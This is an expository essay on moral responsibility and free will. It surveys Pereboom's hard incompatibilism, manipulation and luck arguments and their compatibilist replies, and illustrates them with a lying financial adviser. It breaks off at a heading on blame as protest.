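# Moral responsibility without libertarian free will: hard incompatibilism, its rivals and the role of definitions

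## Free will, determinism and the senses of moral responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an action when their relation to it makes praise or blame appropriate. For a long time philosophers almost took for granted that this relation requires free will, and they argued about whether anyone could have free will if the past determines the future. Many now doubt that people have libertarian free will (the name is unrelated to the political doctrine), which requires some choices to be undetermined and yet under the agent's control. Few of these doubters conclude that nobody is responsible for anything. Some think responsibility requires less than libertarians suppose, while others think we should give up one kind of responsibility but can keep several others. It is often hard to tell how far they disagree, because "free will" and "responsible" each have more than one meaning.

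In a hypothetical case, a financial adviser tells a client that a fund is safe, knowing that it is not and that the sale will earn him a bonus. The client believes him, moves her savings into the fund and loses them. Most people would blame the adviser, who was sober, sane and under no threat, and who understood that lying to a client is wrong.

They would not blame him merely for causing the loss. If he had checked the fund carefully and recommended it in good faith, he might have caused the same loss, but the client would have far less reason to blame him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference between causal and moral responsibility with a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. "Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as in an adviser's responsibilities to clients, but the free will debate does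 not concern that sense.

### Determinism, alternatives and sources

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a century before the adviser's birth, combined with the laws, left only one way for that meeting to go. It does not follow that anything forced him. He wanted the bonus, weighed the risk of discovery and made up his mind, and under determinism his wanting and weighing are among the causes of the lie.

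Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics yields probabilities, but physicists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret them, as Derk Pereboom explains in *Free Will* (2022). David Bohm's interpretation adds hidden variables that make the universe deterministic. In the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, particles collapse at random into definite locations. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is deterministic, though events look random to an observer confined to one world. Even if particles behave randomly, the randomness may be negligible at the level of neurons, as it is for engineers who design bridges.

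Determinism seems to remove the adviser's ability to do otherwise. According to Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, if determinism is true, the lie is a consequence of the remote past and the laws of nature. The adviser has no say over either, so he has no say over the lie that follows from them. Compatibilists think free will could exist even if determinism were true. Older compatibilists answered that "he could have told the truth" means "he would have told the truth if he had chosen to", which can be true even if determinism is. But the same can be true of someone with an overwhelming compulsion, who would have acted differently had they chosen to but could not make that choice. So the simple analysis fails, though more recent compatibilists have tried to repair it.

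A second worry concerns where the action comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), early modern philosophers mostly thought free will had two sides: an agent must have the freedom to act differently, and must also determine his own actions and so be their source. They disagreed about what makes an agent the source. Classical compatibilists required only that the agent's own strongest desires cause the action, and by that standard the adviser is the source of his lie. Thomas Reid held in 1788 that the person himself must cause the determination of his will, and that if another being causes it, the deed belongs to that being. Incompatibilists, who hold that free will could not exist if determinism were true, still disagree about why. Some think determinism removes the freedom to act differently. Others think the real problem is that the adviser's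 greed goes back, through upbringing and inheritance, to things he had no part in.

Libertarians usually hold that an adviser who lied could have told the truth, given exactly the same past, laws and thoughts up to the moment of decision, and that the choice was up to him. The second claim matters as much as the first, because a random twitch in the brain that tipped him towards lying would make the lie undetermined without giving him any more control over it. Critics of libertarianism press this point hard. The indeterminism must also be more than negligible. Pereboom observes that if every action were 99.9 percent probable given its causes, people would technically escape determination, but it would make no practical difference.

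### Four definitions of "free will"

Whether the adviser lied of his own free will depends on which of the four senses Pereboom distinguishes is meant. If free will is the ability, at a given time, either to act or to refrain, the adviser had it only if he could have held back from lying at that moment. If it is the ability to act without being determined to do so by causes beyond one's control, the answer depends on whether determinism is true, at least of his brain. If it is the ability to act rationally, in response to reasons, he almost certainly had it, since he would have kept quiet had he known that the call was being recorded. Finally, if free will is whatever control in acting a person needs in order to be morally responsible for the action, nobody can say whether he had it without first saying what responsibility requires.

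The senses are old, and people have often failed to distinguish them. Descartes presented his account of the will in the *Meditations* as simple, but Pereboom finds the first three senses in a single sentence of it.

Pereboom proposes choosing among definitions of free will by asking which one separates the parties to the debate. This rules out responsiveness to reasons, because virtually everyone agrees that human beings generally have it. It also rules out freedom from determination, since compatibilists could hardly maintain that this is compatible with determinism. The ability to do otherwise and the control needed for responsibility remain. The control definition must be more specific, because nearly everyone grants that determinism leaves room for responsibility of some sort, for instance a sort whose whole point is to reform wrongdoers. Pereboom therefore settles on the control needed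 for the kind of responsibility that involves basic desert.

The principle is attractive because it guarantees that there is something to argue about, but it does not guarantee that the resulting definition matches what most people mean by the words. Still, much of the profession has taken the same approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists more than a dozen philosophers, both skeptics and their opponents, who define free will through the control that responsibility requires. The notable exceptions are John Martin Fischer and Bruce Waller, who each separate the two concepts. Fischer thinks responsibility could survive the loss of one kind of freedom, and Waller, a skeptic about responsibility, calls his view the reverse of Fischer's.

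Under the responsibility definition, the other three senses become possible requirements for moral responsibility. Most libertarians hold that the adviser deserves blame only if he could have refrained, his action was undetermined, and he was responsive to reasons. Many compatibilists require only responsiveness to reasons.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

When the client learns of the lie, she will probably resent it. P. F. Strawson, in his 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", called attitudes like resentment reactive attitudes because they respond to the good or ill will that people show in their conduct. A colleague who hears the story may feel indignation on her behalf, and the adviser himself may feel guilt. Gratitude is the corresponding response to good will. These attitudes can be out of place for two different reasons. If the adviser had believed the fund was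 safe, he would have an excuse, because he would have shown the client no ill will. If he were a small child, or so impaired that nobody could reasonably demand better of him, he would be exempt from that demand.

Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to an agent if it reflects who she is, which Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* as expressing her character and values. Suppose an adviser lies to a client to earn a bonus. The lie is attributable to him because it shows how little he cares about the client's security compared with the bonus. An agent is accountable for an action if she is open to blame or sanction for it. Holding the adviser accountable goes beyond thinking badly of him. It means demanding honesty of him and treating him adversely for failing to provide it, as when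 the client rebukes him, the firm dismisses him or a regulator fines him. Such treatment has to be fair because it can hurt, and questions of fairness do not arise in the same way when one merely notes what the lie reveals about him. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011), describe the contrast as one between being responsible and holding responsible.

An action may be attributable to someone who is not fully accountable for it. Suppose that an adviser who lied to a client grew up in a family of swindlers who taught him from infancy that clients are there to be cheated. The lie would still express his values, perhaps more purely than it would without that upbringing. Yet Watson allowed that blame might have to soften where someone's circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for the standards he violated.

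Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability, the sense in which an agent can fairly be asked to justify an action. The client can ask the adviser for his reasons for telling her the fund was safe, but it would make no sense to ask him to justify his height. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability involves assessing a person's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others, so a person may be responsible in one sense and not in another.

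Angela Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division into three senses and maintains that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In one of her arguments she uses Shoemaker's example of a married couple, George and Martha. George gives Martha carnations every anniversary although she has hinted for years that she wants something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In another version, he has several affairs and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Smith then imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so it would be odd if he had now become responsible in a new sense. Smith concludes that the flowers and the affairs differ only in how serious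 the failing is.

This counts strongly against anyone who identifies the kind of responsibility by the blamer's reaction. It counts less against Watson's version, in which accountability depends on what treatment the wrongdoer is fairly liable to, whatever anybody in fact feels. The disagreement also matters to readers of this literature because the same word can carry different commitments. Smith's "answerability" already supports resentment and reproach. Pereboom uses the word for a forward-looking kind of responsibility, justified by what holding people responsible achieves. On his usage, the client's question to the adviser is a first step towards the adviser's reform and perhaps towards their reconciliation, and no skeptic need object to it.

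### Basic desert

The regulator might fine the adviser to deter other advisers, or because he deserves it. The second reason may rest on the first. In 1955, John Rawls described a practice with two levels, in which judges and juries look only at what the offender did, while the practice as a whole exists because of its good effects. Within such a practice the adviser does deserve his fine, but the desert is not basic, because it depends on a further justification. Other philosophers rest nonbasic desert on principles that people would agree to.

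In Pereboom's definition of basic desert, a wrongdoer who was sensitive to the wrongness of the act would deserve blame or punishment "just by virtue of having performed the action", and a person who acted in an exemplary way would likewise deserve praise or reward. He specifies that the wrongdoer would experience the blame or punishment as painful or harmful. In his 2014 formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, he mentioned only deserving blame and praise. Philosophers dispute how much harm the concept of basic desert should include.

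A thought experiment that goes back to Kant helps to isolate the basic sense of desert. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there, and he hates so deeply that he will never reform. Punishing him would not protect anyone, deter anyone or improve him, and no society remains whose members could have agreed on rules. Many people still judge that he deserves to suffer severe punishment. We can strip down the adviser's case in the same way by supposing that the client is dead and without heirs, the firm has dissolved, nobody else knows about the lie, and the adviser has retired for good. If it would still be fitting for him to suffer a little simply because he lied knowingly, he deserves blame in the basic sense.

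Attributability involves no claim about basic desert, and neither does answerability on Pereboom's reading. Accountability is harder to classify, because the client's anger and the regulator's fine could be justified either because the adviser basically deserves them or because they protect other clients. An onlooker could not tell from the anger or the fine which justification applied.

### Where the positions stand

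Skeptics in this debate deny that anyone is morally responsible in the basic desert sense. Skeptics used to be hard determinists, who held that determinism is true and rules out free will. Few now rely on determinism, given the state of physics. The more common position is hard incompatibilism, which holds that people lack the free will needed for basic desert whether or not determinism is true.

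Only a minority of philosophers deny free will. In the most recent PhilPapers Survey, from 2020, 1,758 people answered the question on free will. According to PhilPeople's *Free will* results page, 59.16 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83 percent libertarianism and 11.21 percent no free will. Another 2.50 percent found the question too unclear to answer. Opinion changed little between 2009 and 2020. Across comparable departments, support for compatibilism rose from 59.08 to 62.81 percent, while libertarianism fell from 13.75 to 12.81 percent and the denial of free will from 12.24 to 10.03 percent.

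These figures support the claim that libertarians are a minority. They are weak evidence of how many philosophers believe in basic desert, because the question mentioned only free will and left respondents to define it. A compatibilist who thinks the adviser deserves blame just because he lied would have chosen the same answer as one who thinks blame is a useful institution. The survey also had no separate options for semicompatibilism, which Fischer defends, or revisionism, whose best-known proponent is Manuel Vargas.

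| Position | Free will | Moral responsibility | The adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | It requires undetermined choices under the agent's control, and people make some. | People can deserve blame and praise in the basic sense. | He deserves blame if the lie was undetermined and up to him. |
| Compatibilist | It could exist even if determinism were true, and most compatibilists add that people have it. | Determinism is no bar to it. Many accept basic desert; some rest desert on good effects or agreement. | He is to blame, since he understood his reasons and acted on them without compulsion. |
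| Semicompatibilist | Determinism may rule out the ability to do otherwise. | It is compatible with determinism all the same, because it does not require that ability. | He is to blame if he guided his own conduct in response to reasons, even if he could not have told the truth. |
| Revisionist | The common concept of free will or responsibility contains errors, and philosophers should correct it and keep it. | People are responsible under the corrected concept. For Vargas, good effects justify the practice. | He is to blame, though perhaps not for quite the reasons people usually suppose. |
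| Hard incompatibilist | People lack the free will needed for basic desert, whether or not determinism is true. | Nobody is responsible in the basic desert sense. Attributability and forward-looking answerability remain. | He does not basically deserve to suffer, but the client may demand an explanation and the regulator may stop him from doing it again. |

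## Hard incompatibilism and the case against basic desert

Pereboom reaches hard incompatibilism by eliminating the main accounts of the control that basic desert requires. These are the compatibilist accounts and three libertarian ones, which differ over how an undetermined choice comes about. Event-causal libertarians hold that earlier events, such as the agent's having a desire, cause a free choice without determining it. Agent-causal libertarians hold that the agent herself, not just events within her, causes it. Non-causal libertarians hold that a free choice needs no cause. In *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Gregg Caruso outlines Pereboom's argument that the control described by the compatibilist, event-causal and non-causal accounts is not enough for basic desert, and that agent causation would be enough but probably does not exist.

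Pereboom never asserts that determinism is true. His case against compatibilism is enough if it is, because libertarians are then wrong about us, but he also needs his case against libertarianism if determinism is false. A reader with no view about quantum mechanics could accept the whole argument, although the objection to agent causation relies on physics.

Pereboom thinks someone could deserve blame without having been able to do otherwise, provided they were the source of the action in the right way. He therefore needs to show that determinism stops people from being the source of their actions in that way. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is of little use to him because it concerns alternatives.

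### Professor Plum

Pereboom argues for this with four versions of one story, in which Professor Plum decides to kill White for some personal advantage and succeeds. In every version Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for free action. The decision would satisfy Hume because it fits Plum's character, which is often selfish, and no irresistible desire drives him to it. Plum wants his desire to kill White to move him to act, as Harry Frankfurt's theory requires. He responds to reasons in the way John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require, since he would have held back if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He can also generally recognise moral reasons and act on them, as Jay Wallace requires. The process in his brain is the same in every version, and only the history of that process changes.

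In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he begins to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have decided this if they had not pressed it. Pereboom judges that Plum does not deserve blame, and in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017) he reports that many survey respondents agree.

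In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, so that in his present circumstances he will decide to kill White. They don't interfere again, so the only change from the previous case is the delay. Pereboom thinks that if Plum isn't blameworthy when the interference comes a few seconds before his decision, it would be arbitrary to hold him blameworthy when it comes forty years before.

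Case 3 replaces the neuroscientists with a community that encourages self-interest and violence more than ours does. Plum grows up there, and its training determines how he will reason before he is able to prevent or change it. Training is a familiar way to shape a person, but other people still make Plum into someone who will decide as he does.

In Case 4, nobody manipulates Plum. He has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same decision. To answer the objection that the lack of manipulators matters, Pereboom alters the earlier cases. Suppose a machine that formed by accident, with no designer, had done to Plum's brain what the neuroscientists did. He would seem no more blameworthy than before, so the manipulators' intentions cannot have been what excused him.

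If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and no step from one case to the next introduces a difference that bears on responsibility, he is not responsible in Case 4 either. If determinism were true, everyday wrongdoing would be like Case 4, so the financial adviser who lied to his client would not be responsible either. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases because factors beyond his control determine his decision.

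Pereboom argues that the differences between the cases, such as delay, technique and the presence of other people, have no bearing on desert at all. Although the series can look like a sorites argument, it does not rely on each difference being too small to matter.

### The hard-line reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* reduces arguments of this kind to two premises: an agent manipulated in this way is not responsible, and an agent in a deterministic world does not differ from the manipulated agent in any relevant respect. A compatibilist has to reject one of these premises.

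Hard-liners reject the first premise, that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Michael McKenna, in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), accepts that the cases are alike, so one can argue from either end of the series. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary wrongdoer in a deterministic world. It is not clear that he lacks responsibility there, since if it were, Pereboom would not need the other three cases. Because nothing relevant separates the cases, it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. McKenna only has to show that Plum's responsibility is an open question, not that Plum deserves blame, because Pereboom's argument depends on a firm verdict about Case 1.

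Frankfurt thought that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character, and that the person would then be responsible for the choices it led to. He reasoned that everyone's character comes from circumstances they did not control.

In his answer, as Caruso reports it, Pereboom distinguishes two ways of being undecided about Case 4. A "confirmed agnostic" thinks the matter is unclear and further inquiry would be pointless. A "neutral inquirer" has no opinion yet but is willing to form one in light of new considerations. Pereboom thinks neutral inquiry is the reasonable attitude. A neutral inquirer can treat Case 1 as new evidence about Case 4, and has no reason to stay undecided regardless of what that evidence shows.

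This shows that doubt about Case 4 need not carry over to Case 1, but not what an open-minded person will conclude. Someone might consider Case 1 afresh and decide that Plum, who thought the murder over and wanted to do it, deserves blame after all. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom concedes that the argument is "not rationally coercive" and that he could not call a compatibilist irrational whose intuitions went the other way. To stay consistent, the hard-liner must accept a verdict on Case 1 that many people find very hard to believe.

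### The soft-line reply

Soft-liners agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and look for a difference between that case and a later one. This was fairly easy with Pereboom's original 2001 version, in which the neuroscientists controlled Plum directly from moment to moment. Several critics, including Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, doubted that Plum was an agent at all under such control. Pereboom responded by revising Case 1 so that the neuroscientists press a button just once.

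Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, still distinguishes Case 1 from Case 2. He is unsure about Plum, and at times doubts that Plum is clearly not responsible even in Case 1. But if Plum is not responsible there, Fischer thinks it is because the reasoning that led to the murder was not his own. On the theory he developed with Ravizza, people make their way of reasoning their own by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of their actions and as fair targets of the reactive attitudes. In Case 2 Plum has had a lifetime to do this with the dispositions he started with, as everyone must with the dispositions they are given, whereas in Case 1 the neuroscientists have introduced a mechanism for which he never took responsibility.

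Pereboom answers that momentary outside influences are too common to deprive people of their own reasoning. Hearing that the home team has lost may lead someone to behave badly, and a disgusting smell can make people judge others more harshly, but we would still say that these people acted from their own reasoning. The button influences Plum in the same sort of way, except that its effect is certain.

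Fischer also worries that the neuroscientists may have given Plum an urge he could not resist. Pereboom therefore adds that the neuroscientists calculate that exactly 15 units of egoism will ensure Plum's decision, and they induce no more than that because units are expensive. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live. So Plum could have resisted this amount of egoism in other circumstances. Eddy Nahmias raised the related concern that readers may assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if Plum had been kinder, so Pereboom stipulates that their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units.

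As these repairs show, whatever condition soft-liners say Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can usually rewrite the story so that Plum meets it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, soft-liners therefore need a condition that a manipulated agent could not satisfy even in principle. Buckareff proposes one in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that direct manipulation turns the causal process it enters into a different one, so the result is not an exercise of Plum's intentional agency at all.

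Even if Buckareff or Fischer is right about Case 1, a compatibilist who draws the line there must still say that Plum can deserve blame in Case 2, where neuroscientists designed him from birth to commit this murder. Such a compatibilist takes the soft line on Case 1 but the hard line on the later cases. Fischer is willing to accept this, partly because of where he thinks the burden of proof lies. He thinks his view already has many attractions, including that responsibility does not depend on what physicists discover, so a rough draw over Plum would be enough. He compares himself to a football team that enters the last quarter two touchdowns ahead. Pereboom does not accept that compatibilism starts with this advantage.

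A review of Pereboom's 2001 book, *Living without Free Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises an objection that does not depend on the manipulation cases. It questions his assumption that determinism puts the causes of our decisions beyond our control. Some compatibilists hold that people can act otherwise in a deterministic world, and that if they did, the past or the laws would have been different. In that sense, a person can prevent the actual past and laws from both holding. This is a strange sort of control, but Pereboom needs some argument against it. The natural one is the Consequence Argument, which he hoped to do without.

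### A choice with even odds

If determinism rules out basic desert, the obvious remedy is for some choices to be undetermined. Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who could stop to help the victim of an assault or hurry on to work. Her moral reasons for stopping are as strong as her selfish reasons for going on. Suppose each decision has a 50 percent chance and she hurries on.

An event-causal libertarian would say that her ambition and her belief that she was late together caused her decision without determining it. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom asks what settled that she would go on rather than stop. Her desires and beliefs cannot have settled it, because they made stopping just as likely. On the event-causal view only events are causes, and no other relevant events remain. So nothing settled the decision, and in particular she did not, although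 we expect her to take charge at this point. As Pereboom explains in his replies to other critics, the argument concerns basic desert and leaves open whether her decision was an exercise of agency.

Even odds make the problem easier to see, but it arises at other odds too. If her ambition had made hurrying on 90 percent likely, it still would not have settled which decision she made. Van Inwagen's thought experiment shows the same problem. In it, God rewinds the universe to the moment before an undetermined choice and lets it run again. With even odds, the businesswoman would stop in about fifty of a hundred replays, and no difference in her would explain which ones.

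Mark Balaguer, an event-causal libertarian, is not persuaded by the argument from replays. In his example, Ralph is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. In every replay Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside his reasons influences him. Balaguer thinks nobody could ask for more control than that over a choice between evenly matched options.

Randolph Clarke probably gives the best version of this reply. Libertarians deny that anything before a free decision settles it, so it is unfair to fault their view on that ground. Making the decision settles the matter when it occurs, and the agent is the one who makes it.

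Pereboom grants that this is true in a harmless sense, since once she has decided, there is a fact about what she decided. But by "settling" he means exercising control. An agent settles which action occurs if she determines which one it is and makes the difference between them. On the event-causal libertarian's own account, control depends on what causes the decision, and the decision does not cause itself. One desire and belief could lead her to go to work, another pair could equally well lead her to stop, and nothing else determines which pair causes her decision.

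Pereboom wants people in a deterministic world to be able to settle what they do, so he offers a sufficient condition that covers them. An agent settles whether an action occurs if certain reasons of hers cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. But read literally, this condition also covers the businesswoman, because her selfish reasons caused her to hurry on and their absence would not have. To exclude her, Pereboom has to rely on the requirement that she determine the outcome, and an event-causal libertarian may well ask why control requires that. The objection still has force for anyone who thinks a person deserves no more blame for such a decision than for the fall of a coin, but it is less clear that it refutes someone who disagrees.

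He has given up a related argument that making the causal connections indeterministic could never, alone, give an agent more control than she has under determinism. Christopher Franklin persuaded him that it could if the agent were a cause in her own right.

Non-causal libertarians escape the disappearing agent objection because they deny that control consists in causing anything. Pereboom objects that they cannot describe control without causal language. Carl Ginet, for instance, agrees that an agent makes her action happen, which seems very much like causing it. If she does not cause it, non-causal libertarians still need to explain what her control consists in.

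### Agents as causes

The businesswoman seems to lack the power to settle the matter herself. Agent-causal libertarians say that people have this power. On their view, she causes her decision as a substance, an enduring thing rather than a collection of events, and nothing determines her to cause it. Pereboom finds the idea coherent and thinks it would give her the control that basic desert requires, but he objects that it fits badly with physics.

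If the physical laws are deterministic, an agent's free decision would produce changes in her brain that the laws had not fixed in advance. Either those changes would depart from the laws, or every free decision would, by a huge coincidence, match what the laws predicted.

Probabilistic laws look more promising, because they do not fix what the agent does. But Pereboom argues that the same coincidence arises. If the physical components of a possible action have a probability of 0.32, given the state of the world beforehand, we should expect about 3,200 such actions to occur in ten thousand cases. If the cases are independent, it is about 95 percent likely that the total will fall between 3,110 and 3,290. But if free agents settled each case, unconstrained by the physical probabilities, they could act every time or never. It would be too great a coincidence to believe if they still acted so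 close to 32 percent of the time, and matched every other probability as closely. An agent-causal libertarian could avoid the coincidence by predicting that human brains depart from the statistics, but nobody has observed such departures.

The best reply appeals to the agent's reasons. Free choices are not random, and people's reasons incline them more or less strongly towards an action. If the physical probability of an action matches the strength of those reasons, the frequencies should match as well. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a class of actions that each have a probability of 0.68, where the agents' reasons incline them to act "to 68 percent". In a large enough class, it would be odd if free agents did not choose the action about 68 percent of the time. Pereboom had already answered that an additional cause, the agent, ought to make some difference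 to the frequencies in the long run, but the reviewer sees no reason to expect this.

The reviewer seems right that the match need not be a wild coincidence, but the libertarian must still explain why the physical probabilities line up with the strength of people's reasons. Also, if agents choose in exactly the proportions that chance would have produced without them, no record of human choices could count as evidence that agent causes exist. Pereboom's objection then becomes the weaker one that we have no reason to believe in agent causes.

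### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, thinks that none of this physics matters. His Basic Argument, which has a forerunner in Nietzsche, makes no appeal to determinism or indeterminism. In outline, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer version, it runs:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in certain respects.
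3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way, and have succeeded in bringing it about.
4. They could make such a choice only if they already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must be truly responsible for having those principles, and so must have chosen them too.
6. That choice would require still earlier principles, which they must also have chosen, and so on without end.
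7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody can be truly responsible for what they do.

The financial adviser lied because he cared more about money than about his client. Even if he made himself that way by deciding at twenty to become more ruthless, he would have decided this because he already admired wealth, and that admiration had causes too. If we trace the causes back far enough, we reach his genes and early childhood, for which nobody would hold him responsible.

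A few libertarians try to stop the regress by making sense of self-creation. The main objection accepts the regress but denies that responsibility requires stopping it. Clarke rejects step 2, arguing that what someone does can be up to them even if how they are mentally is not. Alfred Mele observes that many theories of free action try to explain how this is possible. On these theories, choosing to lie may be enough to make the adviser responsible, even though he did not choose his greed.

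Defenders of the argument, such as Istvan, reply that it is very hard to believe that someone could be responsible for an action when none of the factors that contributed to it was up to them. They add that Fischer was wrong to suppose that the argument requires responsibility for every factor. The two sides are then back to their disagreement over Plum, who also chose the murder but not the egoism behind it. The regress shows that people cannot be ultimately responsible for the way they are, but the two sides already disagreed before Strawson's argument about whether moral responsibility requires this.

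The strength of Strawson's argument also depends on how demanding "true" responsibility is. He defines it as the kind of responsibility that would make sense of the idea that people could justly go to hell for eternity. It is plausible that only a being who had made itself could deserve that, but less plausible that the adviser must have made himself to deserve a rebuke.

### Luck

Neil Levy argued in 2011 that luck undermines responsibility whatever the causal structure of the universe. His argument, the Luck Pincer, is that every morally significant act is subject to constitutive luck, present luck or both, and that each kind takes away moral responsibility. Constitutive luck concerns a person's traits and dispositions. Present luck concerns influences at or near the time of the decision that the person does not control, such as a mood, a lapse of attention or which considerations happen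 to come to mind.

He counts something as a matter of luck for a person only if it is significant for them and they have no direct control over it. It must also meet one of two further conditions. Either it could easily have failed to happen, like winning a lottery, or it is a trait that the person might have had in any case but that most members of the relevant group lack, like genius among ordinary classmates.

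Levy's luck pincer applies to libertarians because an undetermined choice could easily have gone the other way, which makes it subject to present luck, and to compatibilists because a person's character is subject to constitutive luck. Some compatibilists answer that people gradually take responsibility for their characters by working on them. Levy replies that every such effort either expresses the character the person already had or depends on present luck, and "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". He adds that many wrongdoers do not know they are doing wrong, often because of bad luck. For example, a sixteenth-century surgeon who infected his patients with unwashed hands was unlucky to live before the germ theory of disease.

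Both premises are open to doubt. Nearly everyone is moderately selfish, and the adviser would have been so in almost any life he might easily have led, so this trait does not seem to be luck by either part of Levy's definition. If he lied out of that kind of selfishness, and nothing about the moment made the difference, the pincer does not seem to apply to his lie. Against the second premise, compatibilists will give the same reply about constitutive luck that they give to Strawson's regress, that people can deserve blame for acting on traits they did not choose. Even Pereboom rejects the claim about present luck. He thinks an agent cause would control her choice because she caused it, even though she might have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances.

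### How much each argument would prove

Some skeptics about basic desert draw stronger conclusions than others. Caruso and Pereboom explain in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that some think moral responsibility in the basic desert sense is incoherent or impossible, while others think it is possible but that our best philosophical and scientific theories give us compelling reason to deny that we have it.

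Strawson's conclusion is the strongest. If the Basic Argument succeeds, no being in any universe could be truly responsible, not even agent causes, because they too would choose in the light of principles they had not chosen. Levy's conclusion is nearly as sweeping, because it covers every morally significant act and does not depend on physics. But it does depend on general facts about human life, such as how widely people's traits and circumstances vary.

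Pereboom's conclusion is the most modest. He allows that agent causes could deserve blame and praise in the basic sense, and denies only that human beings are likely to be such causes. He considers the evidence against agent causation strong but not conclusive. If neuroscientists found that human decisions regularly departed from the physical probabilities in ways that only agent causes could explain, Pereboom, unlike Strawson, would have to reconsider whether people are ever responsible in the basic desert sense.

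## The responsibility that hard incompatibilists accept

Someone who denies that the financial adviser deserves blame for his lie can still want an answer from him. His client has lost her savings, he may lie to other people, and the two of them may have to go on dealing with each other. Pereboom bases his account of blame on such concerns. As Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, blame can protect potential victims, reconcile the wrongdoer with those he has wronged, and improve his character (Pereboom calls this moral formation). These aims can justify blaming the adviser even if he does not deserve to suffer.

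### Calling the adviser to account

Pereboom adapts Michael McKenna's theory, which treats blame as part of a conversation. A wrongdoer starts the conversation with an act that carries moral meaning. Someone responds with blame, and the wrongdoer offers an excuse, a justification or an apology. The other person may then forgive or punish him, and he may eventually regain his full standing in the moral community. For McKenna, the blamer expresses an attitude such as resentment or indignation. Pereboom keeps the conversation but removes basic desert and any emotion that presupposes it.

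The adviser's lie opens the conversation, and it shows the client how little her security matters to him. She asks why he told her the fund was safe and whether he thought that was the right thing to do. Whatever he deserves, she has good reasons to ask, because she is entitled to protect herself and others, and his answer will help her judge whether he is likely to lie again.

If he replies that a colleague gave him false figures, he has an excuse, and she should talk to the colleague. If he admits that he wanted the bonus, he has revealed a disposition that will probably persist unless something is done about it. She can tell him that lying to her was wrong and ask him to change. He may come to see her trust as a reason not to deceive her, and move to a job without sales bonuses. Pereboom wants wrongdoers to change by recognising moral reasons in this way.

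She can also ask for her money back. Caruso and Pereboom argue that victims' rights, together with a weak sense of responsibility such as having caused the loss, are enough to justify compensation. The firm can take him off client work to protect its other customers. Basic desert would be needed only if someone insisted that he suffer for the lie even after he had repaid her, changed his ways and stopped being a danger to anyone.

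Even without that demand, being called to account can hurt. In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Nelkin points out that Pereboom justifies this harm largely by the victims' right to protect themselves. The adviser's pain is then a drawback of the conversation. He may also feel pain at what he did. Pereboom distinguishes two forms of this pain in *The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter of his 2021 book. Guilt, as he defines it, includes the thought that one basically deserves the pain, while regret does not. A skeptic can therefore hope that the adviser feels regret.

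The client can likewise express disappointment, hurt or sorrow instead of resentment. Pereboom thinks these can be just as effective and are less likely to intimidate people or make them stubborn. This is partly an empirical claim, and a man who cares so little about his clients might not be moved by their sadness. For dangerous situations Pereboom also allows fury, an emotion we share with bears and wolves, because it involves no belief about desert.

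Praise works similarly. If another adviser refuses to sell the fund, her manager can praise her to strengthen the disposition that led her to refuse.

Only people who can respond to reasons are suitable partners for such conversations. Many compatibilists regard this capacity as the main condition for basic desert, whereas Pereboom regards it as the main condition for forward-looking blame, so the two sides will usually blame the same people. They disagree in the stripped-down case, where the adviser has retired, the client is dead and nobody else knows about the lie. Pereboom's three aims give hardly any reason to blame the adviser, but a believer in basic desert can say that he deserves blame as much as ever.

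### Blame as protest

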